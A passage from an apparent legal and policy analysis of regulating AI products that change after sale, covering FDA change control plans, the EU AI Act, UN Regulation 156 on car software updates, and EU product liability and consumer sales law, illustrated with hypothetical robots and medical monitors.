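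This is the most direct way any of these laws deals with on-site learning. Such a plan would have set a stated limit on what the kitchen robot could learn. For example, the robot might have been allowed to change the order in which it cleared a counter, but never to push a container that could hold hot liquid. The maker would have had to test that limit in homes like those of both neighbours. The regulator would only have needed to require a limit that made the habit of sweeping harmless, without having to predict the habit itself.

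In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, recommends the same three parts and the same restriction to the original intended use. But it warns that some jurisdictions may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient, and that some do not accept plans at all.

### One permitted change and one forbidden change

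The guidance's first example is an intensive care monitor like the one described earlier. Its maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the monitor detects, be no more than a set margin below the original device's.

The FDA leaves the figures blank, but invented ones show how the test works. Suppose the original monitor detects 90 percent of real emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points, so an update must detect at least 88 percent. The maker tests the new version on records of 1,000 emergencies, and it detects 895, or 89.5 percent. With 1,000 cases, chance could account for a difference of about 1.9 points in either direction. The true figure might therefore be as low as 87.6 percent, so the update fails. If the maker had tested the update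 on 4,000 emergencies and found the same detection rate, the uncertainty would have been just under one point. The lowest plausible figure would then have been about 88.5 percent, and the update would have passed.

In the FDA's version of the scenario, the update is acceptable, so the maker revises the label, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new application.

In the second version, the maker retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed, but it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions, and doctors who rely on a prediction may treat a patient who is still stable.

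The forbidden change is probably the more valuable of the two, and some patients will wait longer for it. The FDA's reason for making them wait is sound, since nobody independent has agreed what counts as a good prediction. It is more troubling that the maker found the new ability by accident. The plan's tests measured detection and false alarms, so they might not have revealed an equally unexpected loss of some other ability.

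Another of the FDA's examples concerns software that helps family doctors assess skin lesions. The maker's plan allows it to extend the software to two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. But the maker needs a new application to offer a version directly to patients. Even if the software is almost identical, a patient who gets a reassuring answer may never see a doctor.

### How many devices have a plan

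The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, in what appears to be the latest version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a version with a decision flowchart and example scenarios, and the agency's summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) still includes the three parts. The FDA intends to finish related guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which it published as a draft in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists this among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

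Most AI medical devices are still authorised without a predetermined change control plan. Of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. The share may have risen since, because the FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, but there is no reliable current total.

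The number is probably low partly because a maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, and this extra work can delay the first sale. IMDRF suggests that makers worried about this could leave the plan out of the original application and submit it with the first change. A young company with one product may reasonably prefer to find out what needs changing before it writes a plan.

Some companies have used their plans. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring without surgery, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same accuracy targets as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The maker also had to check that the update was no worse than the previous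 version for particular groups of patients. The plan's supporters had hoped for substantial changes like this one, tested against targets that the maker had accepted before it knew the results.

Even a well-run plan can only preserve the standard of the original review, which may not be high. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed evidence for some devices. But if the FDA authorised a device because it read stored images accurately, an update that reads them equally well meets the plan, even if nobody knows whether the device helps patients.

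### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment or credit scoring, and AI in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

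The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system within the Act's requirements. The Act's definition of substantial modification has much the same effect for updates the provider sends itself, because it covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment.

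This resembles the American plan, but the Act is much less detailed. It doesn't require a separate protocol with pass marks for each change, though technical standards may fill some of the gap. The larger difference is who does the checking. An independent certification body usually takes part in assessing a medical device, but for most other high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider can therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes, and nobody independent has to see the changes or their limits beforehand.

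Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Most household products fall outside the high-risk class in any case.

### Approving the carmaker's update process

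UN Regulation 156 takes a different approach, which suits carmakers that send out many updates. It applies in the EU and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. The EU has required it for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024.

Before a carmaker can get approval for a new type of car, it needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check and send updates. An authority or its technical service examines these procedures, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The carmaker must show that it can identify the software on every car, find out which cars an update suits, and assess whether the update affects safety or any feature covered by the car's approval. It must keep records of all this for the authority.

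If an update affects an approved feature, a European carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it, and may need an extension of the approval or a new one. A change to automatic lane-keeping could easily require this, because steering has its own UN regulation. An American carmaker could release the same change without seeking approval. If the update affects no approved feature, the European carmaker can also release it without going back to the authority, after following its certified procedures.

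Under the regulation, the software behind each approved system, such as steering, has its own identification number, which an inspector can read from the car through a standard connection. The number changes when the maker changes that software in a way that requires a new or extended approval, so an inspector can check whether the car on the road matches the one the authority approved.

When an update is installed, the car must also check that it is genuine. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state. The maker must tell the driver what the update is for and what it will change. If installing it while driving could be unsafe, the maker must explain how it prevents this.

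A certified process should stop a carmaker from sending a car the wrong software or losing track of what it has sent. It offers less protection against a carefully managed update that has a flawed design. Waymo knew which software was on each taxi when its cars began to pass stopped school buses. Its good records helped it to replace that software quickly, but not to notice the problem beforehand. The regulation also relies on a version number to describe what a car does, so, like recall law, it would be difficult to apply to two units that run the same version but have learned different habits.

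### Should regulators monitor instead?

All of these systems apply only when the maker changes something. Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and colleagues argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), a response to the FDA's proposal of that year, that this is the wrong focus. They wanted regulators to concentrate less on plans for future changes and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment.

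They argue that locking a model does not keep its performance stable, because patients, equipment and the links it has learned between symptoms and disease all change. A model can also give two very similar patients quite different results. Approving a version does not remove these risks, and refusing to let the maker update it may make them worse. Patients need a system that is reliable on new data and treats similar people alike, and a regulator can check this only by continuing to monitor the system.

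In the United States, only a change to the device can trigger the requirement for a new application, so drift, in which a monitor's performance falls while its software stays the same, does not trigger it. A maker can list drift as a reason for retraining in its plan, but plans are optional, and most of the devices authorised in 2024 had none.

Supporters of prior authorisation reply that monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it. Suppose an update to the intensive care monitor raises the share of emergencies it misses from 10 to 15 percent. A hospital with 20 such emergencies a month would need to observe about 250 of them, which takes just over a year, to have a good chance of distinguishing the increase from bad luck. By then the update would have caused the monitor to miss about a dozen extra emergencies. If 100 similar hospitals pooled their records, they could find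 the problem in about four days, but there would still be about a dozen extra missed emergencies across them. Testing the update on stored records before release could reveal the same increase without harming anyone.

Even this calculation overstates how well monitoring works, because it assumes that hospitals learn about every alarm that should have sounded, and often they don't. When an alarm does sound, the staff treat the patient, and it may be impossible to know what would have happened without treatment. Problems are even harder to detect if each hospital's monitor has adapted to its own patients, because the 100 hospitals no longer have copies of the same product, and adding up their results may hide a monitor that has become dangerous.

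Babic and colleagues could answer that stored records describe past patients, so a test before release can miss the problems that worry them. That is a good reason to monitor products after release while still testing before it. The FDA's current approach combines the two to some extent. Its recommended protocol includes monitoring after each update, and its draft guidance of January 2025 discusses plans to detect drift in the data, as *From Bench to Bedside* reports. However, the maker does this monitoring, whereas Babic and colleagues wanted it to become the regulator's main concern.

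In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Such a device may depend on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can change for its own reasons. The device maker can hardly list and test these changes in advance if it neither chooses them nor knows about them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation first, with predetermined plans as one possibility. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

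## Keeping the maker liable while it controls the product

A recall repairs products still in use, and prior authorisation may prevent some accidents, but neither compensates anyone who has already been hurt. Suppose the neighbour with the scalded foot has lost three weeks' wages. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the robot's maker would probably have to cover those wages, because it could still change the robot's software when the accident happened.

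### The argument from control

Under the directive's guiding principle, whoever can still change a product should be liable for how it later behaves. The 1985 defence for later defects was fair to manufacturers that could not change a product after sale, such as the maker of a kettle. The maker of the kitchen robot made every arm faster in February and could have reversed the change the next morning, so the defence should not protect it even if the robot was harmless when it left the factory.

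The maker is also best placed to notice trouble. A household may see its own robot push a kettle off the counter, but the maker can collect reports from thousands of kitchens and correct every robot with a single update. The owner can't inspect the software, and her guests never agreed to anything. Under strict liability, they don't have to find out which engineer was careless. The maker can insure itself and spread the cost over the price of every robot.

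Recital 2 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes too far in describing liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Another recital mentions that some countries have special schemes for people harmed by medicines, and a country could set up a similar one for robots. But if taxpayers financed it, the maker of a bad update would pay nothing for the harm.

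Makers can object that being able to act is different from acting. The household supplied the plastic cups, and nobody at the company told the robot to sweep. Whether the directive is fair to makers therefore depends on how broadly it defines control.

### Software, remote services and control

Article 4(1) makes software a product, which lawyers used to dispute, whether it is installed in a robot or runs on the company's own computers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into its robot is responsible for it there.

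A remote service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker supplies or approves the service. If a company replaces the model behind an oven's voice control and the oven starts to turn on the wrong hob, the oven's maker can't defend itself by arguing that the appliance itself never changed. The maker is not responsible for a failure of the internet connection, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops can itself be defective.

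Article 4(5) defines the manufacturer's control in two parts. The first covers things the maker does or consents to, such as adding a component, sending an update or modifying the product. The second requires only that the maker "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through someone else. The article has no "or" between the two parts, but recital 19 treats the ability alone as control, so a maker that has sent nothing for three years is still in control if it could send an update. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), states explicitly that either part is enough.

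According to recital 18, a maker doesn't consent to another company's software merely by making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid the software. If the robot's owner installs an unofficial program that makes it behave dangerously, the maker has a good argument that the program was never within its control. By contrast, recital 50 describes a television maker that presents a video application as part of the set, although buyers have to download it from another company's website. If the application is defective and causes damage, both companies are liable.

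The principle fits less well when the maker is outside the EU. The injured person can then also claim from the importer, and Article 11(2), which removes a defence for defects caused by updates, applies to importers too. An importer may therefore have to pay for harm caused by an update that it didn't write and couldn't have stopped. It can try to recover the money from the maker, but it bears the loss if it fails. Making importers liable spares victims from having to pursue a distant company, but it can't be justified on the ground that the importer controls the software.

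### Judging a product that has learned

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after it is on the market (Article 7(2)(c)).

The reason, according to Recital 32, is that people legitimately expect makers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. A maker that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This answers the maker's complaint about the plastic cups. The maker chose to sell a robot that would learn from whatever it found on the counter, and small children and plastic cups are common in kitchens.

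Under Article 7 the product must still be defective, even if the recital, read alone, might seem to cover every injury that follows from learning. Recitals only help courts interpret the articles. Suppose the robot learns to wait by the front door for the shopping, and its owner trips over it. She would not have fallen without this habit, but a court could decide that people should expect to walk around a large robot in their own hall. The court would ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, and her personal expectations would not settle the matter. A manual listing every conceivable accident would not make a dangerous robot acceptable either.

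Under Article 7(2)(e), if the maker keeps control of a product after the sale, a court judging whether the product is defective takes into account the moment when it left that control. The directive lists this as one circumstance among several, but section 8 of the German bill, as the government introduced it, makes it the date for judging the defect. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German parliament, the Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) describes the new concept of a defect as dynamic.

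Often the product will not yet have left the maker's control when the accident happens. The sensible solution is then to judge the robot as it was at the time of the accident. The maker need not bring a 2027 robot up to the standard of the 2034 model, because under Article 7(3) a better product or a later update doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective. But if burglars have learned by 2034 how to take over the old robot's arm, people may reasonably expect protection against that, even though nobody expected it in 2027.

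### The defence for later defects

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the defence that protected the maker of the kettle, that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) then removes this defence for defects with any of four causes within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, such as the voice control on the company's computers
- software, including updates and upgrades
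- a lack of updates or upgrades needed to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product.

The maker of the kitchen robot would lose its best argument under the old law, because it would no longer matter when the danger arose. Whether it was there in January, came with the faster arm in February or developed as the robot handled plastic cups in March, the cause is software the maker controls. Recital 50 explicitly mentions machine-learning algorithms. The injured neighbour must still show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the scald, though the directive makes both easier to prove.

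The defence still applies to other causes, so the directive doesn't hold makers liable for all harm caused by internet-connected products. If a relative replaces the robot's power cord with one that is too thin and it gives someone a shock, the maker can rely on the defence, even if it updates the robot every night.

Drift is harder to classify. Suppose an elderly man has a camera that calls for help when he falls. Its maker trained it on people without walking frames, so when he gets one, the camera mistakes the frame for a standing person. He falls and lies on the floor for ten hours. Article 7 supports his claim, because a court must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so. The maker will reply that the camera worked when it was sold and that nobody has changed the software since.

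That reply fails if safety required an update and the maker could have supplied one. The maker might still argue that only updates protecting against attackers count, because recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem. But the article refers more broadly to updates "necessary to maintain safety", and an article should prevail over a recital. On that reading, a maker can be liable for drift even if it did nothing.

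### Defects nobody could have discovered

The development risk defence also survives. In the 1985 version it depended only on the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation, but Article 11(1)(e) also refers to the state of knowledge while the product was within the maker's control.

Suppose a maker places a robot on the market in January 2027, and in May 2030 researchers publish a way to seize control of its arm that no one could have discovered before. If an attacker used the method in April 2030, the maker may have the defence. If the attack happens in August, the maker probably doesn't, because the knowledge then exists and the maker can still send updates. The article joins the two periods with "or", so a maker might argue that it need only show that nobody could have discovered the defect in 2027. That reading would make the extension pointless, and recital 52 refers only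 to the period of control.

The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew, so a maker that never tried its robot in a cluttered kitchen can't rely on its own ignorance. For products that learn, much will depend on how narrowly a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the robot would learn to sweep cups aside. But engineers know that a machine that learns from its surroundings can pick up dangerous habits, so the defence is unlikely to succeed if the court describes the defect as the lack of a safeguard against them.

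Wagner reports that in 40 years of German practice, no manufacturer is known to have escaped liability through this defence. One reason is that Germany's highest civil court allows it for faults in design or instructions but not for faults in manufacture. Wagner still wants to keep the defence because it has left no significant gaps in protection.

Under Article 18, a state that already holds makers liable for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce such liability only for specific categories of products and must justify it by the public interest. Finland plans not to allow the defence, as under the old law, and Hungary limits it for medicines, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states.

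### No contracting out

Article 15 stops makers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. If an owner starting the robot accepts terms that cap compensation at €100, the cap doesn't apply. National laws can't cap the liability either.

The rule applies to very small companies too. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant who was about to start testing his first app for outside users, wrote that the liability rules would matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act would. Someone who sells an app from home will need to either insure against claims or accept the risk of paying them. If the software becomes part of a larger company's product, the two companies can agree that the larger one will not claim its losses back from the smaller one, although an injured person can still sue either of them.

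Larger companies have complained as well. The BDI, the federation of German industry, says in an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) that the new rules tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the rules narrowly. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the German states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly those that make components. The government's bill estimates that disclosing evidence will cost all German companies together an extra €26,000 or so a year, so the government apparently expects few cases, but the bill's summary of costs gives no figure for compensation. Neither side will have much evidence about the size of the burden until courts have decided some cases.

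### Missing updates and no duty to update

According to recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades for a product", but a maker can still be liable because it failed to provide one.

The directive doesn't impose a duty to update, so it gives owners no power to demand an update before anyone is hurt, and regulators no power to order one. It applies only once a defect has caused an injury or another kind of damage that it covers. A maker can therefore leave a known weakness in its robots without breaking any rule in the directive. But if an attacker uses that weakness to swing a robot's arm at someone, the maker has to pay for the harm, even if it never promised any updates.

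Other laws may still require updates. Recital 51 mentions makers' responsibilities for medical devices throughout the devices' life, and EU sales law gives buyers a right to updates that they can enforce against the seller. The liability rule also protects people who have no contract, such as visitors.

The maker's liability is less clear once it ends support. Announcing the end of support may not end the maker's control, because a company that still has the software and a working connection to its robots can send an update even if it doesn't want to. If it loses that ability, perhaps because the robots no longer accept new software, control ends, and the court would assess the robot's safety as of that day. A weakness that experts already knew about would count against the maker, but one they discovered a year later probably wouldn't. This gives makers a reason to cut the connection early.

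### Owners who don't install updates

If an owner ignores a safety update from the maker, the directive addresses the maker's liability in two ways, which can lead to different results.

Under recital 51, a maker is not liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond the maker's control, for example when the owner doesn't install it. Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. Recital 55 applies this to a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented or reduced the damage.

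Suppose the robot was sold with a security flaw. The maker sends an update to fix it in May, the owner ignores the update, and in July an attacker uses the flaw to make the robot injure her. If the court treats the missing update as the defect, recital 51 suggests that the maker owes nothing. If the court treats the original flaw as the defect, the maker remains liable, though perhaps for less than the full amount. The second view seems better here because the robot already had the flaw when it was sold.

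The choice matters even more if the robot injures a visitor. She had no chance to install anything, and under Article 13(1) the maker can't reduce her compensation on the ground that somebody else was also to blame. If the original flaw is the defect, she can claim the full amount from the maker. If the defect is the missing correction, she may get nothing from the maker because of her host's neglect. That would be a strange result for a law meant to protect people without a contract.

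An owner who postpones an update is not always negligent. The neighbour whose cutlery basket stopped working in February has some reason to hesitate before accepting the next update. A court might also ask whether the maker explained that the update concerned safety, since an owner can learn very little from "bug fixes and improvements". Makers can avoid most of these disputes by installing safety updates automatically, but then they bear all the blame if an update goes wrong.

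### A robot from 2027 and an injury in 2038

Article 17 keeps the ten-year limit from the 1985 directive, and the limit applies whether or not the maker still controls the product. Injured people lose their claim unless they start legal proceedings within that time. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Under recital 40, if an update makes the modification, the new period runs from the date the change actually takes place.

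Suppose a maker supplies a robot to a shop on 15 January 2027, and the shop sells it a week later. On 20 March 2029 an update changes the robot enough to count as a substantial modification. On 10 June 2038 the robot breaks a visitor's wrist. The table compares this case with two others that involve no substantial modification.

| What happened to the robot | Ten years begin | Ten years end | Claim for the injury in June 2038 |
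|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification on 20 March 2029 | 20 March 2029 | 20 March 2039 | Possible |
| Only ordinary updates | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2037 | Too late |
| Only ordinary updates, including a faulty one on 1 May 2038 that causes the injury | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2037 | Too late |

With the substantial modification, the visitor has a little over nine months to go to court. She would normally have three years from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the ten-year limit expires first. Without the modification, her rights would have ended almost 17 months before the robot touched her. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but this does not cover a broken wrist.

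In the last row of the table, the maker still controls the robot in 2038 and sends a bad update that leads to a visitor's injury within six weeks, yet it owes nothing under the directive. Recital 57 justifies the time limit on the old grounds that products age and safety standards rise. That is a good reason to release the maker from liability for the robot's worn hinges, but it hardly applies to software the maker wrote a few weeks earlier. This result conflicts with the directive's own principle that a maker stays liable while it controls the product. The visitor would have to rely on national law, usually by proving that the maker was careless.

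Her lawyer might also argue that, because software is a product, the update of May 2038 is a new product with its own ten-year period, but this will probably fail. The definitions don't clearly rule it out. However, the directive also treats updates as components, and under recital 58 an update that isn't a substantial modification should not affect the original product's period. That recital would have very little effect if every update started its own period.

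The restart also seems to cover the whole robot. If the 2029 update changed only the arm's behaviour but the battery catches fire in 2038, the Article 17 period still runs from 2029. A different company that modifies and resells the robot escapes liability if it proves that the defect is in a part it didn't affect, but the original maker doesn't have this exemption.

### Products sold before 9 December 2026

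Whether the old directive or the new one governs a product depends on when it was placed on the market, meaning when it was first supplied commercially in the EU for distribution or use. If a maker delivered a robot to a wholesaler in November 2026, the old law applies even if a family bought it in January 2027.

If the maker substantially modifies that November robot with an update in March 2029, and the robot injures someone in 2030, the directive doesn't expressly state which law applies, but there is a good argument for the new one. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product that someone then makes available counts as a new product, and under recital 40 the update itself counts as making it available. A product is by definition placed on the market when it is first made available, so on this argument the modified robot was placed on the market in 2029.

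A maker would answer that this argument rests almost entirely on recitals. The articles on the changeover refer to "placed on the market", which can happen only once. For modified products, Article 17 instead uses "made available", which suggests the drafters did not think an update placed the robot on the market again. The robot is also the same object that the wholesaler received in 2026, and its maker set the price under the old law.

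The argument for applying the new directive is somewhat better. The maker chose to make a major change after the new rules began, so it can't complain that they took it by surprise. The argument is stronger still for a company that rebuilds and resells old robots, because Article 8(2) treats that company as the manufacturer. But this is a prediction. No court could have decided the question before the directive applied, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle it.

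Under the old law, the maker could argue that the defect arose after 2026, and the injured person's rights would end in November 2036. Under the new law, the maker loses that defence and the ten-year period runs until March 2039. If the update is not a substantial modification, the old law almost certainly continues to apply. Two neighbours with the same robot and the same faulty update may then have different rights because one robot left the factory six weeks earlier.

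### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If a faulty app deletes someone's family photographs, its maker may have to pay to restore them, though it may owe nothing if the owner has a free backup. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old rules' €500 threshold for property damage.

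The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. If an update ruins the robot's motor, the owner has no claim for it under the directive, even if she paid €3,000 for the robot, and she has to turn to sales law. She also can't claim by treating the update as a separate product that damaged the robot, because the directive excludes damage to a product by a component that its maker added.

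The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. The neighbour with the old cutlery basket has suffered no damage that the directive recognises, so she can't recover the cost of paying someone to load the dishwasher. Breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive, although other laws may provide compensation.

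Property that people use only for work is also excluded. Wagner finds this absurd, because if a defective product causes a crash, the owner of a private car can claim for the damage to it but the owner of a delivery van can't.

The most important gap for AI services may be information, which Recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. Wagner concludes that a maker is not liable under these rules if its chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice that makes someone ill. A company could then replace the model behind its chatbot and make the advice worse without becoming liable under the directive, though it would be liable if the same model controlled a robot's arm. Wagner defends the exclusion, arguing that the concept of a defect is poorly suited to weighing freedom of information against other rights. Courts might still disagree about how to distinguish advice from a malfunction,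 since the recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. According to Faegre Drinker, only Hungary had finished by June, and 13 states, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant public progress. Germany has since met the deadline. Its parliament adopted the new act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Other states may also have acted since June.

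Austria appears certain to be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky found only a justice ministry draft on the parliament's website. Consultation on it had ended on 12 November, and the government had not yet introduced a bill.

The delay can affect an injured person because a directive binds governments and generally doesn't let one private party sue another. If a robot placed on the market in January 2027 hurts someone in Austria before the new act is in force, the court would have to apply the old Austrian statute, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The ministry's draft is meant to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and parliament could keep that date and apply a late act retroactively. If it doesn't, the injured person might have a claim against the Austrian state for failing to act in time.

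Countries that meet the deadline may still end up with different rules. The directive generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient, but the Finnish and Swedish drafts made one of the rules on proof easier for injured people to use. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by 9 December 2030, when the oldest robots it covers will be almost four years old.

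## Giving buyers a right to the product they were promised

The neighbour with the old cutlery basket paid for a robot that loads the dishwasher, but since February she has loaded it herself. She can't claim for this under the EU's liability directive, which excludes purely economic loss. A recall wouldn't help her either, because a robot that can't load a basket isn't dangerous.

Consumer organisations argue that most unwelcome changes are like this one. Nobody gets hurt, but the buyer loses something she paid for.

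### The case for a lasting right

The Norwegian Consumer Council (2026) observes in *Breaking Free* that a furniture company can't send employees into a customer's home to repaint the dining table or remove a leg, but the maker of a connected product can make similar changes remotely. Samsung sold smart fridges without adverts for $1,899 to $3,499, then began updating them to show adverts when idle. After the smart home company Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owners introduced a subscription of about €100 a year. Customers who didn't pay lost important functions of thermostats and lighting controls already installed in their homes.

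Competition does little to stop makers from worsening a product after they have sold it. Someone who dislikes a restaurant's new menu can eat elsewhere next week, but someone who has just bought a €3,000 robot would have to pay for another one, whose maker may be able to change it too. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Digital products and services are getting worse*, the council's director of digital policy, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad, adds that the damage often comes from many small changes that seem trivial one at a time. Few people would go to court over any one of them.

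As makers can point out, updates also give buyers things they never paid for, such as better navigation in a five-year-old car. But the owner never agreed to give up another function in exchange.

### What the seller owes under EU law

Directive (EU) 2019/771 gives the buyer a right against the seller. The robot must have the functions described in the contract and come with any updates the contract mentions. It must also have the qualities that are normal for such products and that a buyer can reasonably expect, given the maker's advertising. If the maker advertises that the robot can load any dishwasher, the shop is generally liable if it can't.

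Sellers can't remove this protection with a line in the small print saying that functions may change. The European Parliament and Council allow a product to fall below the normal standard only if the seller specifically tells the buyer at the time of the contract which characteristic falls short, and the buyer expressly and separately accepts this.

The seller must also ensure that the buyer hears about and receives the updates needed to keep the product in conformity, including security updates. How long this lasts depends on the contract:

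- If the contract provides for a single supply of software, as with the program that moves the robot's arm, the updates must continue for as long as the buyer may reasonably expect.
- If it provides for a continuous service, such as voice recognition on the company's computers, the duty lasts for two years from delivery, or for the whole agreed period if that is longer. The seller is liable for any fault in the service that occurs or appears during this time, and has to prove that the service was in conformity.

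The directive does not specify how long a buyer may reasonably expect to receive updates. Recital 31 suggests that the period would normally be at least as long as the seller's liability for faults, and could be longer for security updates. A court would probably expect a washing machine to get updates for longer than a cheap toy, but neither the shop nor the buyer can work out in advance exactly when the obligation ends.

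This duty covers only maintenance, so the shop never owed the neighbour a faster arm. The articles don't mention updates that take a function away, but under recital 30 the seller should bring the product back into conformity if an update from the seller or the software's supplier causes a lack of conformity.

The neighbour would normally have to ask for repair or replacement first. A replacement robot would run the same software, so the obvious remedy is another update that lets the robot load her basket again. If the seller doesn't provide one within a reasonable time, she can ask for a lower price or end the contract. She can't end it over a minor fault, but the seller has to prove that the fault is minor. Suppose the robot cost €3,000 and would be worth €2,700 if it couldn't load such baskets. The price reduction would then be 10 percent, or €300.

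An amendment in the directive's text since 31 July 2026 extends the seller's liability by 12 months, once only, after a repair. Its drafters were probably thinking of repairs in workshops, but the wording doesn't exclude a repair by software update.

Her claim still has weaknesses. The shop may argue that nobody could reasonably expect the robot to load such an old basket. The shop also can't rewrite the software itself, so it has to put pressure on the maker, or compensate her and try to recover the money. But a right against the shop survives the maker's bankruptcy.

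### Changing a digital service

People who buy a digital service separately, such as a chatbot subscription or online photo storage, have rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019). Its Article 19, which the online services Better Regulation and Lexaris reproduce, deals directly with changes that go beyond keeping the service in conformity. A company that supplies a service over a period of time may make such a change on these conditions:

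- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company describes it reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. It must also explain the consumer's right to leave.

The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from the notice or the change, whichever is later. Suppose she has paid €120 for a year's access to a chatbot, and the company makes it much worse after four months. If she leaves at once, she should get back €80 for the remaining eight months. She has no right to leave if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version stays in conformity.

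Recital 75 gives examples of valid reasons, such as adapting the service to new technology or to more users. It is less clear whether a wish to earn more from advertising would count. A member state can't add its own list of forbidden changes, because the directive fully harmonises the rules on modification.

### Software built into a product

Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 doesn't apply to the kitchen robot. The directive excludes software that a product needs to perform its functions if the sale includes that software, even when another company supplies it. Sales law governs such software instead, and the sales directive has no equivalent of Article 19. If the article did apply, the maker would have needed a valid reason for speeding up the arm, and would have had to warn the neighbour about losing her basket if the loss was more than a minor drawback.

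Voice control that comes with the robot therefore counts as part of the sale, while a recipe service that the owner subscribes to later does not. In 2018 the Council of the EU acknowledged that this test leaves room for interpretation, which is why the law presumes that software is part of the sale when there is doubt. The presumption usually helps buyers, who can take every complaint to one shop. But it can hurt them when the software changes in ways they don't want, because Article 19 doesn't cover software that is part of the sale.

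Oddly, someone with a €10 chatbot subscription has a right to advance notice and to end the contract, while the owner of a €3,000 robot has to show that her product no longer conforms. She has a reasonable chance of succeeding if the robot has lost a useful function. The owner of a fridge that now shows adverts will find it harder, because the fridge still keeps food cold and the screen still works. A court would have to decide whether people who buy an expensive fridge can reasonably expect it to stay free of advertising.

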